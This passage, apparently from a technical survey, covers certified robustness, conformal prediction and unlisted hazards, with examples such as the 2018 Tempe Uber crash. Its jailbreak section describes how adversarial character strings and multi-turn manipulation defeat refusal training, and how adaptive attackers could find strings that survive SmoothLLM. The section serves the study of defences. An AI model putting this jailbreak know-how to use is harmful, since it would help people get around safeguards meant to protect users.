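Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives much weaker guarantees when the threat model limits the largest change to any pixel value. If each of d values changes by ε, the change has L2 length ε√d. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image in three colours has 150,528 values, so this length is about 388ε. A certified radius of 1.0 therefore covers changing every value by the same amount only if that amount is at most about two-thirds of one brightness step.

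Covering changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, a common limit, would take a radius of 12.2. Even if the network were right on 99.9% of noisy copies, σ would have to be 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white, and that much noise would probably make the image unrecognisable.

CIFAR-10 images are far smaller, so the comparison with deterministic certificates is closer. At a limit of 2/255, which corresponds to a radius of 0.43, smoothing certifies at least 57% of images, against 65.1% for AD-CERT. At 8/255, which corresponds to a radius of 1.74, smoothing certifies about 7%, against 40.4% for SortNet. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other measures of change. They proved that the set certified with Gaussian noise is exactly an L2 ball when nothing more is known about the network.

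### Computing cost

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds per image with the diffusion method and 10,000 copies, or 23 seconds when their system also chose the noise level.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. It replaces the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold on a sample of typical images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their label.

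On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 noisy copies of each. The single-copy test approved 56.1%, or 51 copies per image were needed counting those used to choose the label. Sending the rejected images through the full procedure raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 copies per image. The test's 5% failure rate is a share of all inputs, so it could be nearly 9% of the approved ones. It is also an average, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter may find some on which the test fails far more often.

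*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The method calculates how the noise passes through a local linear approximation of the network. The theorem needs a valid lower bound on p for the real network, so the radius is only an estimate unless a proof also bounds the approximation error.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit a Gaussian cluster for each class to the output of a pretrained network and calculate the radius from a formula, without using noisy copies. The formula requires an upper bound on how much the network stretches distances, which is hard to obtain for a large network.

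### Deleting words

Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so smoothing for text usually hides or deletes some of them at random. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of single-word insertions, deletions or substitutions.

Suppose a program deletes each word with probability 90%, and the classifier is right on 98% of the shortened texts. If an attacker substitutes six words, all six are deleted with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the shortened text could then also have come from the original. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong whenever an altered word survives, so its accuracy falls by 47 percentage points to 51%, which is still a majority. With seven substitutions, this lower bound falls to 46%, and the certificate fails.

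At a deletion rate of 50%, the argument cannot certify even one substitution, because the altered word survives in half the copies. The classifier therefore has to work from a small part of the text. Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of longer texts, which can usually spare more words. They report these results for RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's chat models:

| Task | Average length (words) | Accuracy, at least 90% deleted | Mean certified edits | Accuracy, at least 95% deleted | Mean certified edits |
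|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 57.0% | 0.99 | 48.4% | 1.41 |
| IMDB film reviews, two ratings | 231 | 88.0% | 2.86 | 85.3% | 4.26 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 97.9% | 5.65 | 96.2% | 9.64 |
| Spam | 228 | 97.7% | 6.25 | 97.7% | 11.58 |

Spam detection stays accurate with 95% of the text deleted, probably because a few words are enough to identify spam. These certificates allow a 5% chance of error, compared with the usual 0.1% for images.

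*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and computes the radius on a filtered version of the input. An attacker edits the original text, so the guarantee holds only if those edits cannot change the filtered version by more than that radius. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem with their choice of noise level and solved it by certifying that choice as well.

### Jailbreaks

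A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chat model give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. The SmoothLLM defence changes characters at random in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM that assumes the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24 in each copy. If k is 8, at least 8 of the added characters change in 86% of copies. With ten copies, the chance that the attack fails on at least half is 99.9%. Image certificates cover even the worst attack up to a given size, whereas this certificate relies on the attack being fragile in this way.

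Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate fell as more characters changed but did not reach zero. Their fitted curves level off at 1.3% or 4.3%, depending on how SmoothLLM picks the characters. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes. With ε at 5%, the example gives 82% per copy and 99.6% for ten copies.

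This calculation is valid only if ε holds for each attack string separately, but the measured rates are averages over many strings. If one string in 20 survived almost any change, the average would still be 5%, and no amount of voting would stop that string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence, but an attacker who knew about SmoothLLM could look for such strings.

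An error in a proof can also produce an impressive certificate. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a random 70% of the user's tokens (words or parts of words) in each copy of the prompt and reports an average certified radius of 14.6 edits. Let ρ be the probability that no edited token survives. The proof requires the winning answer to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem states the condition as 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by one. For a single edit, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points, which is impossible. The edited token survives in 70% of copies, so a single trigger word could decide the vote.

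### Is a count of edits the right measure?

Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. It can be too broad, because inserting "not" takes one edit and may reverse the meaning of a short review. A certificate that covers this edit proves that the classifier will give the same label despite the reversal. Edit distance can also be too narrow, because a paraphrase may replace most of the words without changing the meaning. The number of texts covered can mislead too. For the median film review it is more than 10¹⁴ at 90% deletion, but the great majority of these texts must be gibberish, since a substitute can be any word.

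Some researchers restrict the changes to synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours among numerical representations of words, and requires the label to stay the same however many words an attacker swaps for synonyms. This restriction excludes most gibberish, but also inserted words and rephrased sentences. It also depends on the representations, which may place "good" close to "bad" because people use the two words in similar sentences.

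Certificates of this kind are harder to apply to chat models than to spam filters. A spam filter's certificate covers small changes to an existing message. A jailbreak written from scratch, perhaps as a long story or a series of friendly questions, has no original text from which to count edits. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite work in which manipulation over several turns of conversation raised the success rate of attacks by up to 32 percentage points.

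## Guarantees estimated from a sample of past cases

A designer who doesn't know how inputs might change may still have a record of the system's past performance. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began to develop in the late 1990s, uses such a record to give a guarantee about the next case. It assumes that the next case resembles the recorded ones, but it needs no noise model or limit on input changes. It works with any predictive model, including a neural network too large for a verifier to check.

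### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe in general form. Take the stopping car again. Suppose its engineers have 999 past approaches for which they later measured the true gap, and they want a lower bound on the next gap that is wrong at most 10% of the time:

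1. Choose a score that is high when a prediction is bad. Here it is the reading minus the true gap, because only readings that are too long are dangerous.
2. Calculate the score for each of the 999 approaches.
3. Sort the scores and call the 900th smallest q. With n cases and an error rate α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new reading y, report that the gap is at least y − q.

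If q is 0.69 m, a reading of 30 m gives a lower bound of 29.3 m. The engineers have to choose the score before they look at these 999 cases. A model trained on the same cases would fit them better than it fits new ones, which would make q too small.

The proof assumes that the past approaches and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If there are no ties, the new score is at most q exactly when it is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000, which has probability 900/1,000. Ties can only raise the probability, so the coverage is at least 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also shows that, without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n +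 1), which is a tenth of a percentage point here.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the sensor's errors. A bad sensor or a badly chosen score makes the bound less informative but not invalid. However, the 90% is an average over possible records as well as new cases. For a particular record of 999 independent approaches, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%.

The number of recorded cases also limits how small an error rate the method can guarantee. For a risk of one in a thousand, q is the largest of the 999 scores. For one in a million, the required rank exceeds 999, and the method gives no bound until the engineers have 999,999 cases. The Gaussian noise model gave a margin for that risk only because it assumed the shape of the distribution.

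### Average coverage and coverage for each case

Suppose a tenth of the approaches took place in rain, which doubles the standard deviation of the sensor's error from 0.5 m to 1 m. If the errors are Gaussian, this mixture would give a q of 0.69 m. The bound then fails on 8% of dry approaches and 25% of wet ones, which averages to the guaranteed 10% over all approaches.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions with 95% coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older ones. A patient would rather have 95% coverage among people who share their exact age, symptoms and family history.

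No useful method can guarantee that without further assumptions. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method has the required coverage for every distribution at almost every value of a continuous input, its intervals must have infinite expected length. This is because the record almost never contains a case with exactly the same input, and unless we assume smoothness, the outcome at that input could differ completely from the outcomes at nearby inputs.

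Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. It can be met by raising overall coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the requirement with much shorter intervals than this. The requirement is hard to meet because it covers every possible subgroup, including ones that nobody could describe.

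If the designer names the groups in advance, calibrating each one separately solves the problem. In the example, dry approaches get a margin of about 0.64 m and wet ones 1.28 m, and each group has 90% coverage. However, each group needs enough past cases of its own. With fewer than nine wet approaches on record, the method gives no bound for rain at a 10% error rate.

### Controlling other losses

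Coverage treats every miss alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the degree of caution and B the largest possible loss. The designer picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

In effect, the rule gives the next case the largest possible loss. With 999 past cases, losses between 0 and 1, and a target of 10%, the past losses can total at most 99.

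They tested this on a model that marks the pixels of polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and the target was 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This is very close to the target, but a system could meet the target either by missing a tenth of each polyp or by missing one polyp in ten entirely.

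The rule can fail badly if more caution sometimes increases the loss. Suppose, for example, that a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise, and the designer wants at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. Raising the threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers can rise.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with this by measuring how stable the choice of threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves, in the ranking of cases by confidence, when one case is left out. The accuracy of the answers is then at least

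1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) × (average K)/(n + 1)

With 999 cases, α at 10% and an average K of 5, the guaranteed accuracy is 89.1% instead of 90%. K tends to be small if the system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average K by resampling the data, but this doesn't prove a limit on the penalty.

### Testing exchangeability

Exchangeability is an assumption about the future, so no test can confirm it in advance, but a monitor can look for evidence against it while the system runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard test as a series of bets. For each new case, the monitor calculates p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

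For example, a bettor who starts with $1 could multiply their capital by 1.5 − p after every case. This factor averages 1 under exchangeability, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the system's errors grow, p tends to be small and the capital grows. According to *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), an alarm that goes off when the capital exceeds $100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

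The test takes time to react. Even if every new score were the highest so far, this bettor would need 12 cases to get past $100. The monitor also needs the true answer for each case, so it may react only after the system has done harm.

Exchangeability can also fail without making predictions worse. Prinster and colleagues describe a tool that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the ordinary test may raise an alarm even though the predictions remain good. Their version of the test adapts to such mild changes. It is designed to raise an alarm if the patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

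### Correcting for a known shift

Suppose the car moves to a region where half of all approaches take place in rain instead of a tenth. If the errors in each kind of weather stay the same, the coverage of the old margin falls from 90% to about 84%. Tibshirani and colleagues restore 90% coverage by weighting each past case by the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old one. Wet approaches get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and dry ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the margin rises to about 0.95 m. Because a few wet approaches now have such large weights, the 999 cases are, by a common rule of thumb, only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

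They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test cases. After they made some kinds of input more common, coverage fell to 82.2%, and using the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%.

Reweighting old cases works only if the weights are known or accurately estimated and only the mix of inputs changes. It does not help if the sensor ages and its errors grow in all weather. If the new inputs include some that never occurred before, such as snow, there are no old cases of that kind to reweight.

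### Bounding the loss from an unknown shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage a designer can lose without knowing what has changed. Give each past case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence of scores would change if case i and the new case swapped places. The measure is total variation, which designers also use to define ambiguity sets. They proved that

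lost coverage ≤ Σwᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σwᵢ)

The bound is zero if the cases are exchangeable. If they are independent but not exchangeable, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two cases' distributions.

For the car in the rainier region, the bound on the loss is about 24 percentage points, while the actual loss is 6. If dᵢ compared whole cases, including the weather, instead of only their scores, the bound would be 64 points. A designer can rarely calculate these figures, because that requires knowing the distribution of future cases.

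The bound is more useful for choosing weights. If each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, and the last abrupt change happened k cases ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is about 37 percentage points when k is 100 and 5 when k is 300.

Barber and colleagues tried these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values, against a target of 90%. Weighting the scores raised coverage to 89.0%. When they also gave recent data more weight in the prediction model, coverage rose to 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary method's. As a control, they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, and the ordinary method then covered 89.9%.

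In another test, they predicted how the Democratic vote in American counties changed between 2016 and 2020. They used counties in the Eastern time zone, which tend to report early, to predict the rest, and ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of those. They add that if a new case is entirely unlike the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Adjusting online

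Another approach is to correct the error level as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working level αₜ, which changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, every miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and every success raises it by 0.0005.

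If αₜ falls below zero, the method accepts every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds one, the method accepts no answer and must miss, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each miss and each success moves it by a fixed amount, the share of misses must approach α. With these settings, the share after T predictions is within 181/T of 10%, for any sequence of data.

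After 1,000 predictions, the bound still allows the average to deviate from its target by 18 percentage points, and getting within one point takes 18,100 predictions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this long-run average as a weaker guarantee, suitable for shifts so large and arbitrary that the other extensions no longer apply. A useless method could achieve it by accepting every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. The car could satisfy it and still miss on every approach during the first icy morning. The method also needs to learn the true answer after each prediction.

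In practice, it can do much better than the bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals, averaged over two years, stayed close to 90%.

### Filtering what language models write

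Language models often mix true and false claims in one answer. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed splitting each answer into claims, giving each claim a confidence score and deleting those below a threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how they choose the threshold. People or software label every claim in a set of past answers as true or false. Each answer's score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. With 999 labelled answers, setting the threshold to the 900th smallest score ensures that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim.

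This can delete much true material. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, attribute this partly to the score, which depends only on the false claim with the highest confidence. One badly overconfident estimate can therefore raise the threshold for every claim. Their method ranks the claims by estimated probability of being true and keeps them in that order until adding the next would bring the product of their probabilities below the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.85, it keeps the first three claims, whose product is 0.87. If every claim had a probability of 0.99, it would keep only 16, because many small risks add up.

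Noh and colleagues average the estimates from several language models and calibrate each group of questions separately, for example by type of medical question. They report that the method reached its target coverage and kept substantially more claims than earlier filters. The coverage proof doesn't require accurate estimates, and inaccurate ones only make the filter delete more claims.

For descriptions of images, *IntroConformal* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain after filtering. With a 10% limit, every description with 20 claims could contain two false ones. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter, if the filter removes true claims first, so the basic rule for risk control needs some adjustment to cover it. The paper counts an empty description as having no risk, and an empty answer also satisfies Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee, so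 a system can meet either target without telling the reader anything.

Deleting claims one by one can also damage an argument. If a filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third may still be true but is no longer supported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that keeps each claim together with the claims it depends on, but its guarantee assumes that the true dependencies are known. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers the model towards whole answers with high factuality scores as it writes. It reports that this gives more useful results than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depend on one another.

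### Agents that take many steps

An agent that takes ten steps, each with 90% coverage, would get all ten right only 35% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors are seldom independent, because each step depends on earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrating each step separately therefore gives no guarantee for the whole task. It also warns that agents built on the same model can make the same error and confidently agree on it.

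The solution is to treat a whole task as one case. *CoFineLLM* (2025) does this for the missions of a robot that follows spoken or written instructions. It scores each past mission by the language model's confidence in the correct action at the step where that confidence was lowest. At each step of a new mission, the robot lists every action in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set from these scores. If missions are exchangeable, the correct action is on every list in at least 90% of missions, even though the steps within a mission depend on one another.

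An operator might want the agent to ask for help whenever a list does not contain exactly one action. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) cautions that the share of tasks in which the agent asks for help generally differs from the share in which a list omits the right answer. If a list contains a single wrong action, for example, the agent carries on without asking. The guarantee limits the share of tasks with such omissions, but nobody can observe that share during operation because the right answers are unknown.

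Dietterich has used whole-task calibration to predict failure before an agent starts. His *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021) describes an assistant that forecasts a range for its cumulative reward at every step, so that a person can decide whether to let it proceed. The target was for 80% of runs to stay within their range throughout. On a task about controlling an invasive tree, the uncorrected forecasts met the target in none of 16 tests, and the conformally corrected forecasts met it in all 16. On battles in the video game StarCraft, the uncorrected forecasts met it in 2 of 16 tests and the corrected ones in 5, or in 14 after allowing for sampling error.

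All these guarantees require future tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. This can fail because users change what they ask once they see what a system can do, and attackers choose inputs that the system handles badly.

### No failures in n trials

The simplest guarantee from a sample applies when the system has not failed in any trial. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n trials without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand.

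Safety engineers often require that aircraft systems fail catastrophically no more than once per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 machines running day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software by experiment.

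*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The roads, the weather and the software would also have to stay representative throughout, and a major software update could mean starting again.

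### Getting by with fewer tests

Prior evidence can reduce the number of test hours needed. Suppose that proofs and design reviews justify a 90% probability that the failure rate is one in a billion per hour, and that otherwise it is one in a million. Three million failure-free hours, a thousandth of what the 3/n rule requires, then raise the 90% to 99.4%. But if the worse possibility were one in 100 million instead, the same test would raise it only to 90.2%. Most of the saving comes from the assumption that a bad system would fail far more often than a good one, which the test cannot check.

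Engineers can also concentrate testing on difficult conditions. If conditions that make up a thousandth of all driving cause every failure, three million hours in those conditions are enough. The engineers have to know which conditions these are and how common they are, and simulated tests have to reproduce them faithfully.

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed even further if the redundant computers failed independently. Three computers that each fail in one hour out of a thousand would then all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testing each computer for 3,000 hours would be enough. If even 1% of failures had a cause that affected all three, they would fail together about once in 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several independently written versions of a program. Programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult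 inputs, and confirming by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours.

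## Threats that nobody listed

Every threat model omits something. Redundant computers, for example, can fail together from a shared cause that nobody listed. When an omitted event occurs, a guarantee remains true but no longer implies anything about what the system will do, as with the stopping car's guarantees on ice.

This limits how much a proof can do for overall safety. Suppose the car fails with probability at most δ on trips where the threat model holds, and the threat model does not hold on a share ρ of trips. The overall probability of failure can then be as high as

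δ(1 − ρ) + ρ

If δ is one in a million and ρ is one in a thousand, this limit is about 1,001 in a million. A perfect proof, with δ = 0, would lower it only to 1,000 in a million. The proof cannot provide a value for ρ, because ρ depends on events the proof does not describe.

### Ranges, combinations and missing variables

The simplest omission is a value outside the assumed range. Suppose the designer assumed a braking rate between 6 and 8 m/s², and worn tyres lower it to 5. The system already has a variable for braking, so a wider interval would include this value. A monitor that measures deceleration could also detect the problem.

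A threat model can also get every range right and still be wrong about how the listed threats depend on one another. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) attributes the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 partly to the mistaken assumption that defaults could not become highly correlated. Suppose an investment loses money only if more than 100 of 1,000 mortgages default, and each defaults with probability 5%. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is below one in a billion. Now suppose the default rate is 20% in a recession, which has a 5% chance of happening, and 4.2% otherwise. The chance of a loss rises to 5%, but checking the mortgages one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each still defaults with probability 5%.

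The hardest omission to handle is an event for which the model has no variable, because there is then no interval to widen. Dietterich's examples are COVID in chest X-rays and the Onewheel, a powered one-wheeled board that may be missing from a driverless car's training data. The model has to treat the new thing as something it already contains, so the car might label the rider a pedestrian and predict walking pace.

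### The crash in Tempe

Real accidents can be harder to classify. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

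The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and its software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². With the same speed and braking, the car in the earlier examples needs 28.6 m to stop. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 107 m. The car therefore had plenty of room to stop, but its software did not predict that she would enter its path.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted a path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane, for example, and treated "other" objects as stationary. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would walk across the road, but only by extrapolating their movement while it continuously classified them as a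 pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one. Each time it changed her class, it also discarded her earlier positions:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
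| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision likely |

At that point the software suppressed braking for one second, a feature that Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed the software to slow down only gradually in such cases, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s). The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a video on a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

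Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had met such pedestrians, and their training covered them. But the software had no variable for a pedestrian's intention to cross away from a crosswalk, so under Dietterich's definition that intention was an unknown unknown, like ice for a car with no road-surface variable. The woman's position and speed were known unknowns, and the software could have represented her movement if its classification of her had been stable. The classification may have been unstable because a person pushing a bicycle fits none of the software's classes well.

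Even if Uber's engineers had proved that the car would stop for every object whose path it predicted correctly, the proof would not have applied during the 4.4 seconds when the prediction was wrong.

After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and braked in time.

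### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The sensors and software may work exactly as designed, but the design may not be adequate for the situation, or people may misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

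| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm that the vehicle copes | Change the design or restrict its use, then test the result |
| **Unknown** | No specific remedy needed | Search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

A hazard is "known" here if the developer knows about it, even if the system's model does not represent it. Under the standard, the crossing in Tempe was a known hazardous scenario, although the software had no goal that matched it. Uber's staff already knew about the hazard, so the company only needed to act on that knowledge. The NTSB likewise concluded that the company had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk".

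Developers cannot test unknown scenarios one by one, but they can look for them by driving on public roads, combining conditions at random in simulation and studying reports from vehicles in use. Dietterich recommends also looking for near misses, including ones that a car's records would not show. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car may record that it kept the required distance of 2 m. To find the hazard, someone has to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

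Developers can estimate how often unlisted scenarios will occur with a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds of incident seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a developer has recorded 10,000 incidents and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, and it doesn't estimate how serious a new kind would be.

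### Robust yet fragile

Protecting a system against listed hazards may even make it more vulnerable to others. This idea goes back to the physicist Jean Carlson and to John Doyle, who had found the counterexample to guaranteed stability margins. Their theory of "highly optimized tolerance" holds that systems designed for high performance are robust to the disturbances their designers planned for but fragile to rare disturbances and design flaws. Carlson and Doyle's *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents this robustness and fragility as inevitably linked.

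Dietterich argues that conventional safety engineering leaves systems open to new kinds of failure. On this argument, resources are limited, so designers try to minimise cost or weight while meeting their safety requirements. Any safety margin beyond those requirements adds cost or weight, so the best design tends to lie at the edge of what the requirements allow. The calculation gives no value to margins against unlisted hazards, so designers who follow it remove those margins whenever doing so improves the result. A small change that nobody listed can then make the system fail.

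The standard illustration is a forester who wants to harvest as much timber as possible, but a spark will burn the whole patch of trees it lands on. Firebreaks between patches limit the damage but take up space. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* points out that a forester who knew exactly where the next spark would land could leave just that spot empty. The forest would then have no firebreaks, so a spark that landed one tree away would burn everything.

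If the forester knows only how likely sparks are in each place, the best patches are larger where sparks are rarer. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the rule that the area of a patch should be proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the density of sparks. If sparks are eight times as rare in the southern half of a forest as in the northern half, its patches should be four times as large. Suppose they cover 2% of the forest each, and the northern ones 0.5%. The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of 0.89%. The average area burned is then:

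| Design | Sparks as expected | North and south reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patches | 0.67% | 1.83% |
| Equal patches | 0.89% | 0.89% |

Optimisation reduces the expected damage by a quarter but doubles it, compared with equal patches, if the forecast is the wrong way round.

The NETLIB study supports part of the argument, because tiny errors in the data ruined some of the optimised plans. But the robust plans were almost as good on the original objective, so good plans were available further from the limits set by the constraints.

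Newman and colleagues raised a similar objection. They gave large fires extra weight in the forester's objective, which made disastrous fires far rarer. In a simulated forest of 128 × 128 sites, the average yield fell only from 90.4% to 90.0% with moderate risk aversion and to 88.8% with stronger risk aversion. They conjectured that these designs would also withstand gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the pattern of sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They also found that the model describes real forest fires poorly, because large fires are much more common than it predicts.

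The theory's claim that fragility is inevitable therefore seems too strong. Optimisation creates fragility when designers don't require or reward a safety margin, and a general margin may reduce performance only slightly. Engineers build such a margin into railway bridges by giving them extra strength.

More worryingly, safeguards can themselves create threats. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that most of the complexity in complex systems exists to make them robust, but can also make them fragile in new ways. The Tempe crash provides two examples. The one-second delay protected the car against false alarms but also delayed its response to a real emergency. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the new system's radar. When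 the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model of car, the original system either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

### The Knightian blind spot

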